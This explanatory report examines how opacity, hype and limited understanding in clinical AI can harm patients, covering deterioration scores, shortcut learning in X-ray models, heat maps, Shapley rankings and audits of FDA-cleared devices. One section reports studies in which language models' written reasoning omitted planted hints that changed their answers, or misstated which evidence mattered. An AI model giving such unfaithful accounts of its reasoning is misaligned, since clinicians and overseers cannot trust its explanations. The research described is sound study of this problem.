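# Opacity, hype and limited understanding in clinical AI: how they lead to harm, and how a model's conclusion can be contested

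## What clinical AI models do, and what opacity, hype and contesting mean

A clinical AI model is software that has learned from data and informs decisions about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or access to care. Some read scans. Others estimate the risk that a patient on a ward will get worse, write advice and summaries in ordinary language, or help an insurer decide what to pay for. Critics worry that people cannot find out how a model reached its output (opacity), that its promoters claim more than the evidence supports (hype), and that the people who use it do not know where it fails. There is also the practical question of what a patient or clinician can do when a model's conclusion looks wrong.

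### One patient and one score

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman with an infection is on a general medical ward at Stanford Hospital in 2021. Nurses enter her pulse, temperature and blood pressure into the electronic health record, and the laboratory adds her blood results. Epic Systems, which makes the record software, also makes a model called the Epic Deterioration Index. Every 15 minutes, the model uses 31 measures from her record to calculate a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher predicted risk that she will need the hospital's rapid response team, move to intensive care, go into cardiac arrest or die.

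A model's score has no effect on care until somebody chooses a threshold for acting on it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Stanford with a threshold of 65, so a score of 64 triggers no alert. When a patient's score reaches 65, the software alerts her nurse and physician and prompts them to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The alert does not require any particular action. They may change her treatment, watch her more closely, or decide that she is fine and do nothing further.

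This process can go wrong at every stage. A nurse may mistype a reading, the model may have been trained on data from patients unlike the one being treated, the alert threshold may be too high or too low, and a tired physician may dismiss a correct alert or believe a false one.

In Stanford's own validation, the score's precision and recall at the cutoff of 65 were both 20%. Roughly one alert in five came before a real deterioration, and the alerts missed roughly four in five deteriorations. The program still seems to have helped. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just below 65 with those just above it, reasoning that the two groups differ in little except the alert. At the cutoff, the alert and huddle were associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the combined rate of rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests (95% confidence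 interval 0.8 to 20.1). Deaths did not change significantly, and the main result was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included patients more than 9 points from the cutoff. The study tested the whole program at once, so the huddle may account for some or all of the improvement.

### Who sees the output

On that ward the output goes to the people at the bedside, while in image reading a specialist receives it as a label, a highlighted region or, more recently, a draft report. Radiologists at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago review AI-written draft reports and remain responsible for the final decision, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

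Large language models (LLMs), which learned from text and answer questions or write documents in ordinary language, have spread quickly. In a survey reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI inside the health record in 2024. By June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic had adopted software that drafts clinical notes, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. A 2026 American Medical Association survey found that 81% of physicians used AI, according to Garewal (2026) in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*.

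Some of these tools summarize the patient's record. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes Oracle's new assistant for hospital nurses, which offers voice search and summaries. Unlike a risk score, a summary has no threshold to dispute, and the nurse can't tell what it leaves out without opening the full record. When a patient asks a chatbot a medical question at home, no clinician sees the answer.

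In coverage review, the model's output goes to someone at the insurer. Many insurers require prior authorization, which means they must approve care before they will pay for it, and a model can inform that decision. The patient and the doctor typically see an approval or a letter of refusal, without a score. Hospitals now use software to dispute denied claims too. Epic told the Journal that about 1,000 hospitals use its tool to draft appeals.

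### Three sources of opacity

People call a model a "black box" for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In the standard division, from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), a model can be opaque because a company or state keeps it secret, because its users lack technical training, or because machine learning is itself complex. Burrell had spam filters and credit scoring in mind, but *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) applies the same three causes to medicine.

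The Stanford score is a good example of secrecy. Gallo and colleagues identify it as a logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A statistician with the weights could calculate a patient's score by hand. But Epic had not publicly shared the details of the model's structure, parameters or training when *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* compared it with other scores. One of these, Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS), does a similar job with an openly available formula. An Australian tool in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* computes its score from vital signs and a few observations of behavior. Either one badly abnormal reading or several mildly abnormal ones can raise the score, and a nurse can see which from the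 chart.

Some people can't understand a model because they lack training, and publishing its weights would not help someone who has never learned what a weight is. Pennic (2026), in *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report*, cites a finding by KLAS, a firm that surveys users of health technology, that 75% of clinicians lack guidance on the AI in Epic's software. This doesn't prove that they don't understand it, since some people teach themselves, but it is a bad sign for tools that shape bedside priorities. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* describes deterioration scores as guides to which patient needs attention first and when to call for help. A nurse who doesn't know what goes into such a score can follow the ranking but has little basis for questioning it.

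Complexity is the hardest of the three to remove. Deep learning models pass data through many layers of simple calculations, sometimes hundreds, and Doyen and Dadario argue in *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* (2022) that no human can follow the result in full detail. This problem is different from secrecy. The developers of VitalCare, a Korean model that predicts patient deterioration, have published its main inputs, which are five vital signs, the patient's age and, where available, laboratory results. But because VitalCare is a deep learning model, a doctor who knows every input still cannot trace how they produced a score of, say, 40. Even experts who have the code, training data and trained parameters struggle to explain how these combine into a decision, according to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022).

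Burrell's three kinds of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure can address secrecy, teaching can address lack of training, and complexity calls for either an interpretable model, whose calculation is simple enough for a person to follow, or a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) instead distinguishes opacity that comes from power, from the method of processing, and from the data themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's category of complexity to regulators, whose difficulty can come from volume alone. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has more than 1,250 AI devices to oversee. Burrell's classification is the most useful on a ward because it indicates who would have to act.

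### Hype and limited understanding

Hype means claims about a model's abilities that go beyond the evidence. Because hype is a property of the claim, one can test for it without asking users. The test is to compare what the seller or press release promised with how the model performed in external validation, which uses patients from a place or period that played no part in building the model.

The best-known case is IBM's Watson for Oncology. Doyen and Dadario recount that IBM teamed up with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in 2013, promising better cancer diagnosis and treatment decisions, and that MD Anderson ended the collaboration in 2017 because the software had not met its goals. Doyen works for an AI company, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the field. The case is suggestive but weak evidence of hype. A promise to improve cancer care is much harder to check than a numerical claim like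 "detects 80% of cases", and a collaboration can fall short for reasons other than the software's accuracy.

Limited understanding is a gap in what the user knows about a model. To test for it, one can ask a clinician or patient what the model predicts, which patients its makers tested it on, and how often it is wrong. It differs from the lack of technical training in Burrell's scheme, though the two are easily confused. A physician may know that four in five alerts on her ward are false without knowing how logistic regression works, while a data scientist who understands the mathematics may be unaware that the model misses a particular group of patients.

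Hype and limited understanding can also occur separately. A doctor may misunderstand a model whose product leaflet is cautious, simply because they never read it. Exaggerated claims may do little harm in a hospital that has tested the model itself. Finding exaggerated marketing therefore does not show that anyone believed it.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Checking a claim requires four measures, which are easiest to see in a made-up ward of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the condition that the model predicts. The model's sensitivity is 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it correctly leaves 90% of the patients without the condition unflagged.

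| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Staff receive 114 alerts, and 16 of them are right. That share, 16 out of 114 or about 14%, is the positive predictive value (PPV), which some researchers call precision. Most people who hear "80% sensitive and 90% specific" would guess something far higher. The trouble is that healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy swamps a high success rate among the ill. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who are ill:

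$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same model flags 160 ill patients and 80 healthy ones, so two in three of its alerts are correct. Because PPV depends on how common the illness is, a PPV measured at one hospital may be a very poor guide to the PPV at another.

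Developers like to quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The ward above contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so with an AUROC of 0.895 the model would rank the ill patient higher in about 17,500 of them. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare the illness is, so a nurse cannot work out from it how many of her alerts will be false.

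VitalCare shows how much this leaves out. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, several of whom work for its developer, ran it on 48,790 admissions to a Korean hospital and tried different thresholds on its 0-to-100 scale:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
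| 15 | 78% | 84% | 19.2 |
| 29 | 59% | 95% | 6.4 |
| 60 | 19% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

All three rows describe one model with one AUROC, 0.895. A common statistical rule for balancing sensitivity and specificity gives a threshold of 15. Jang and colleagues preferred 29 because they judged the alarm burden at 15 too heavy for a real ward, but the higher threshold missed more patients and gave about half an hour less warning. The AUROC also depends on which time points are included. When they kept only those at which VitalCare and two older scores could all produce a result, it fell to 0.832, still above 0.743 for NEWS. The area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the rarity of events into account, was only 0.05 out of a possible 1. A reader who took the AUROC of 0.895 to mean that nine alarms in ten are right would be badly wrong.

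### Override, contest, appeal, lawsuit

If the woman at Stanford looks worse and worse while her score stays at 40, her nurse may call the rapid response team anyway. This would be an override, a clinician's decision not to follow a model's output. An override takes effect at once but doesn't change the model, which will make the same mistake with similar patients. Overrides are also ambiguous evidence of model error, since a clinician may ignore an alert because it is wrong or because there have been too many that day. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends that hospitals track override patterns alongside alert burden and patient outcomes, which would help distinguish these two reasons.

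If the nurse then reports that the score missed an obvious decline because of a faulty oxygen reading, and asks for a correction, she is contesting the output. Contesting an output means challenging it as mistaken and asking someone to reverse it. A patient can also do this, for instance when an AI summary lists a disease she has never had. Contesting requires grounds and someone with the power to make a change. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much a person must know about a model to have grounds.

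An appeal is a formal procedure for contesting a decision. If the woman's insurer refuses to pay for her rehabilitation, she or her hospital can ask a reviewer to overturn the refusal. The appeal is against the insurer's decision, and it can succeed without anyone examining the model behind that decision.

A lawsuit can compensate the patient after the damage is done, but it cannot undo the hours she went untreated. She would generally have to prove that a fault or a defect caused her injury. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* identifies proving causation as the point where AI's complexity hurts victims most, because even a post-hoc explanation may not be enough to show it.

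### The claim under test

The worry about opacity, hype and limited understanding comes down to a chain of four events. A model errs. Nobody notices in time. Someone acts on the error, or fails to act because of it. Then, when the patient or a clinician does object, nobody can get it corrected. Lasting harm of this kind needs all four, so its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{unnoticed error}) \times P(\text{uncorrected} \mid \text{acted-on error})$$

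Halving any one factor halves the total if the others don't change. But changing one may change another. For example, a hospital that trusts its staff to catch mistakes may buy a worse model.

Each suspected cause would act at particular links. Hype could make harm more likely at the first link, by putting a poorly tested model on a ward, and at the third, by making its output more persuasive. Limited understanding would mostly affect the second link, together with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. Opacity could matter at the second link, where a clinician has no reasoning to check, and at the fourth, where a patient has nothing specific to dispute. Each of these empirical claims could be false even if the others are true. If clinicians who can read a model's whole calculation catch no more of its errors than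 clinicians who see only the score, then opacity is not what makes errors go unnoticed, though it may still make it harder for a patient to get one corrected.

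## Arguments about whether opacity makes harm more likely

The best-known argument that opacity is dangerous has four premises. A model can learn a shortcut, which is a pattern that accompanies the disease in the training data without being a sign of it. The shortcut also works on the test data, so the model's reported accuracy is high. Users cannot see that the model relies on a shortcut. Eventually the model misdiagnoses a patient who has the disease without the pattern, or the pattern without the disease.

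### A pneumonia model and the hospitals it could recognize

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on past cases, and the model can come to rely on any pattern that helps produce that match. If the X-rays of sick patients tend to have a certain marker in the corner, the marker is as useful for this as a cloudy patch in the lung.

In the standard demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a deep learning model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

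Much of the model's AUROC of 0.931 had little to do with the patients' lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scored 0.861. By a rough calculation from those rates, nearly three-quarters of the ill-and-healthy pairs used to compute the AUROC matched an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, so recognizing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Recognizing the hospital does not help to rank patients within the same hospital, where the trained model scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

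Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both places. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

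A model that can recognize a hospital does not necessarily use that information, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
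|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, recognizing the hospital could not improve the model's predictions, and the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the gap in rates widened, it looked better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the figure for the widest gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. Still, it is hard to think of an explanation for the pattern other than the model recognizing the hospital.

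The study therefore supports the premises that models learn shortcuts, that shortcuts raise scores in ordinary testing, and that they fail elsewhere. It gives much weaker support to the premise about opacity, because the researchers found the shortcut by comparing results across hospitals, without reading any of the network's almost seven million parameters. A hospital that tested the model on its own patients would see the drop in accuracy even if it never learned the cause. No doctor treated anyone based on this model's output, so the study shows only how harm could happen.

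Some shortcuts work at every hospital, and these make a better case against opacity. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well at any hospital whose test images include treated patients, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis.

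*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a more alarming example. Models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved lives. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. Validation at another hospital with the same admission policy would have confirmed the pattern.

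Training methods, as well as explanations, can guard against shortcuts. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes training a pneumonia model so that its output does not depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Staff often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. The model trained this way did better at outside hospitals than one with standard training. But someone first had to suspect that the view could mislead the model, and the chest tube and the asthma rule are dangerous mainly because nobody may think to look for them.

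### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on knowing how treatments work. Hatherley and colleagues, who disagree with him, report his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century though nobody is sure why it works. In London's view, evidence that patients get better justifies these prescriptions. A hospital that prefers a simpler model to a more accurate one accepts extra mistakes, and he calls a blanket preference of this kind "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return.

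His argument has some historical support, since treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long favored radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

The analogy with drugs is weaker than it looks, though. An aspirin tablet is chemically the same in Indiana and New York. The pneumonia model was also the same software in both places, but its accuracy depended on who the patients were and how each hospital took its images. London's standard of proven accuracy therefore requires proof at each hospital, and again when the scanners or the patients change. He can accept this, but it makes the standard much harder to meet.

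The asthma case is a bigger problem for him. The model accurately predicted who had died under existing care, but the doctor needed to know who would die without that care. A trial in which doctors acted on the score could reveal the difference, but at some risk to the asthmatics in it. Someone reading the model could find the difference beforehand. Hatherley and colleagues make the broader point that better diagnostic accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes, which also depend on what doctors and patients do with the output. They add that doctors may refuse to use a model they cannot understand, however accurate it is.

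### Whether accuracy costs interpretability

London's argument applies only if the opaque model is more accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data.

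Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules using only age, sex and number of past offenses was about as accurate. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it let the team find and fix faults in the data.

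Rudin also shows how to build the trade-off into the training. One of her methods chooses the model that minimizes

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ set at 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best such model is computationally hard, and she concedes that many organizations lack the staff to do it.

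Rudin's opponents mostly accept the claim about structured data. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), agree that deep learning often has no particular advantage when a prediction uses relatively few items from a patient's record. They think it does have an advantage for images and genetic sequences, which have far more inputs. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a thesis that defends the use of opaque models, doubts that interpretable models can match opaque ones on images as computing power grows. Rudin replies that some interpretability is possible even for images without losing accuracy, but she offers less evidence for this.

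Epic could publish the weights of the Stanford ward score without losing any accuracy, and London's argument does not justify keeping them secret. The other ward score described earlier, VitalCare, uses deep learning, but on exactly the sort of data where Rudin would expect a simple model to perform about as well. VitalCare's higher AUROC than Britain's NEWS does not refute her, because NEWS is a score that nurses can add up by hand. The fair comparison would be with the best interpretable model trained on the same Korean patients. Rudin suggests requiring companies that sell black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task, which would provide that comparison.

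The asthma case also supports her argument. Caruana and colleagues built an interpretable model about as accurate as the best complex ones, saw the asthma term in it, and could remove it.

### What a heat map shows

When developers do use deep learning, they often add a post-hoc explanation. For images, this is usually a saliency map, a colored overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the output. One common kind measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the model's score. Zech and colleagues used another kind to find out what their network was using to recognize the hospital.

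Their network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and reduces it, layer by layer, to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a set of numbers that measure how strongly various learned patterns appear in that part of the image. To get the evidence for "NIH" in one cell, the software multiplies each number by the weight that its pattern has for NIH and adds up the results:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k B_k X_{k,ij} + B_0$$

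Here *X* is the strength of pattern *k* in the cell at row *i* and column *j*, *B<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that pattern, and *B*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. The software then colors the 49 results and stretches them over the X-ray. On a film 35 centimeters wide, each cell is about 5 centimeters wide.

The overlay shows a location in the image but not how the model used it. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a flute, and the maps look almost the same. An overlay's appearance also depends on how it is displayed. So many regions counted as evidence for NIH that Zech and colleagues had to subtract the evidence for the other hospitals, and then the image's average, before the metal token stood out.

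### How a Shapley ranking divides up a score

The usual explanation of a score calculated from a patient's record is a ranking of the inputs by Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. For example, an invented model has two inputs, breathing rate and oxygen level, and gives the average patient a score of 10. One patient's breathing rate alone would raise the score to 20, her oxygen level alone would raise it to 25, and both together raise it to 45.

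How much each input contributes depends on which one comes first. If breathing rate comes first, it adds 10 points and oxygen adds 25. If oxygen comes first, it adds 15 and breathing rate adds 20. The Shapley value is the average over all the orders, so breathing rate gets 15 points and oxygen gets 20. Together they account for the 35 points between the average patient and this one. For a model with a set *N* of *n* inputs, the formula is

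$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v(S)* is the model's average output when it knows only the inputs in *S*. The model cannot actually run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients, sometimes in combinations that no living person would have. With 31 inputs there are more than two billion subsets, and programs generally take samples or use mathematical shortcuts.

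The ranking hides interactions. In the example, 10 of the 45 points appear only when both readings are abnormal, and the method gives 5 to each. The ranking also doesn't show whether oxygen is related to the cause of the patient's decline, or whether the sensor has slipped off her finger. The contributions add up to the score even when the score is wrong.

### False reassurance

Babic and colleagues argue that explanations like these leave a doctor with "ersatz understanding", the feeling of knowing how a model works without actually knowing. Many such explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation cannot be perfect, because if it were, the simpler model could replace the original. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation that even experts cannot account for. People then interpret the explanation to fit what they already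 believed.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam describe how this happens with X-rays in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map for pneumonia highlights part of the lung. That part may contain a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart and some texture left by the scanner, and the map doesn't distinguish between them. The doctor tends to assume that the model used whatever she would have used, so the map can make a shortcut look like sound medical reasoning. Like London, Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather see thorough validation.

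Rudin goes too far when she argues that if an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, nobody can trust the explanation, and so nobody can trust the model. Test results can justify trust in a model, and doctors rely on plenty of tests that are wrong one time in ten. However, imperfect explanations cannot justify trust that the test results don't support.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations are approximations but argues that they can still improve users' working knowledge of a model and the accuracy of doctors who use it. Experiments can test whether doctors make better decisions with them. The metal token case suggests one sensible use, where a heat map gave researchers looking for a fault a lead to follow up. A doctor with ten minutes to see a patient has no opportunity to do that. Babic and colleagues make a similar allowance for research.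 They prefer interpretable models for some decisions, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where patients are owed a clear rule in advance.

### When the model writes its own explanation

An LLM can explain its answer in fluent prose, which is much more persuasive than a heat map. But it generates the explanation word by word, the same way it generates the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation is accurate about what determined the answer. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, so the reasoning text can affect the answer, but it may still leave out factors that mattered.

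Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favors a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions were not about patients, so the percentages are a poor guide to a hospital's current software.

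Katie Matton and colleagues included medical questions in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They used a second model to rewrite one fact in a case, measured how much the first model's answer changed, and compared this with how important the explanation had made that fact seem. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

Doctors also invent reasons after the fact. For both doctors and LLMs, it helps to distinguish, as Hatherley and colleagues do, between explaining a judgment, which means giving its actual causes, and justifying it, which means showing that it is a good one. If an LLM recommends stopping a drug and cites falling kidney function, a doctor can look up the kidney results and decide whether they support the advice. This check works even if the kidney results did not influence the recommendation. But it won't reveal whether the recommendation came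 from a planted hint or a shortcut, so agreement between the rationale and the chart is no evidence that the model will be right about the next patient.

### When the model changes

All these arguments are about a fixed model, but vendors and hospitals update models, often for good reason. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report on a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.76. On a second set of patients from the same institution, whose collection ran almost a year later, the AUROC fell to 0.67. The two collection periods overlapped, so time may not fully explain the drop. They tried retraining the model as one way to address it.

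An update can restore a model's accuracy but also create what Joshua Hatherley calls "update opacity" in *A Moving Target in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), where users cannot understand how or why the update changed the model's behavior. Suppose a patient on the Stanford ward scores 63 on Monday and 67 on Tuesday with identical readings, because the model was updated overnight. Her nurse gets an alert and looks for a decline that hasn't happened. The nurse may also have learned over months which kinds of patients the old version scored too high, and not realize that this knowledge is now out of date.

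A heat map or Shapley ranking for Tuesday's score would not help the nurse much, because it explains only one version of the model at a time. Hatherley considers explanations that compare the old and new versions, model reports that developers keep up to date, and updates that stay compatible with what users have learned to expect. He finds limits in each. Publishing the weights of a simple model would let an expert compare versions, but someone would still need to tell the nurse there was a new one.

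### What the arguments leave to data

In a 2025 review of this debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. That seems about right, but it leaves open the common situation in which a doctor reviews the model's output before it affects the patient's care. How much the doctor's review protects the patient, and whether being able to interpret the model improves that protection, are empirical questions.

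Argument alone also can't establish how often models rely on shortcuts. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, warn that much of the published work on cancer AI still uses past records, single centers or highly curated data, and that strong results may deteriorate at other institutions or on other scanners. Audits at new hospitals can measure how often this happens and how large the drop is, but they would miss an asthma rule that holds at every hospital, because performance wouldn't drop. To find such rules, researchers would have to take models that have passed outside validation, build interpretable versions on the same patients, and count the dangerous patterns they find by reading them. If they found almost none, London's case would be much stronger.

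## Audits of the claims made for clinical AI

Auditors check the claims that companies and research papers make about a model against the evidence, which they can do without studying patients. They may find claims that nobody has tested or that test results contradict. They can't show that a claim changed anyone's treatment or injured a patient, because the documents they review don't record what doctors did.

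### What researchers test language models on

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to help find and sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, and recorded what each had tested the model on.

| Test material | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style questions | 1,704 | 37% |
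| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials, which randomly assign people to have the model or go without it and then follow what happens. Those 19 were about one in 240 of all the studies. Using real patient data is a much weaker standard, since a researcher can meet it by running a model over old records. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

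In the same audit, LLMs did better than humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. The other 67% presumably include some ties as well as human wins. The results depended heavily on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had.

An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues found that only 5% of 519 studies used real patient data, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. The rise to 23% may be progress, or the two teams may have defined real patient data differently. Developers can fairly object that a randomized trial takes so long that the model may be obsolete by the time the results appear. The same delay is also a reason to doubt that old results, good or bad, apply to the version now on sale.

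### What the FDA's files contain

About 97% of AI devices on the US market got there through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker often doesn't have to run new clinical tests. This clearance is therefore weaker evidence that a device helps patients than a buyer might assume, since the device can match an older product that never helped them.

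Auditors have looked for different kinds of evidence behind these devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) searches the FDA's public summaries for any clinical study. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers only radiology devices and counts prospective tests, which use patients who arrive after the test begins. The newest audit, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), counts devices with a registered trial.

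| Audit | Devices | Evidence sought | Devices that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | Any clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* | 717 | Prospective test | 33 (5%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Registered trial with a patient outcome, such as death or disability, as its main measure | 3 (0.2%) |

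The summaries for 218 of the 903 devices state that the company did no clinical study, and those for another 180 don't specify whether it did one. Twelve devices had a randomized study. Only 176 summaries give a specificity, so for most devices a hospital could not estimate the number of false alerts from the public file. A model may also perform worse in practice than its published figures indicate, as Epic's sepsis model did.

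The figure of three devices is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues traced trials through registry numbers on the FDA's summary pages, a method that can miss trials that began after clearance or that independent hospitals ran. They linked just 3 radiology devices to a registered trial, while the radiology audit covered fewer devices and found 33 with prospective testing. The two counts can both be right because companies don't register every prospective test, but the method doesn't support the claim "3 actually tested".

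Missing evidence is also not always a sign of hype. If a company claims only that its program outlines the heart on a scan, it needs to test the outlines, not run a trial with deaths as the endpoint. In 2023 Clark and colleagues examined the claims themselves by comparing companies' marketing with the FDA's clearance documents. They looked for devices that companies promoted as AI although the clearance did not describe them that way. Most of the marketing matched the clearances, but a minority did not. A hospital that buys one of the mismatched products may think the FDA reviewed an AI feature that was never in the application.

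### European radiology products, followed over time

Companies need a CE mark to sell radiology AI products in the European Union. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for the 173 products on the market in March 2023 and found at least one paper for 66% of them, up from 36%.

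Some of the change could have come from new products replacing old ones, but among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with evidence still rose from 39% to 81%. This is good support for the developers' argument that evidence accumulates after launch and that an audit of young products makes the field look worse than it will later, although hospitals that bought early had to decide without that evidence.

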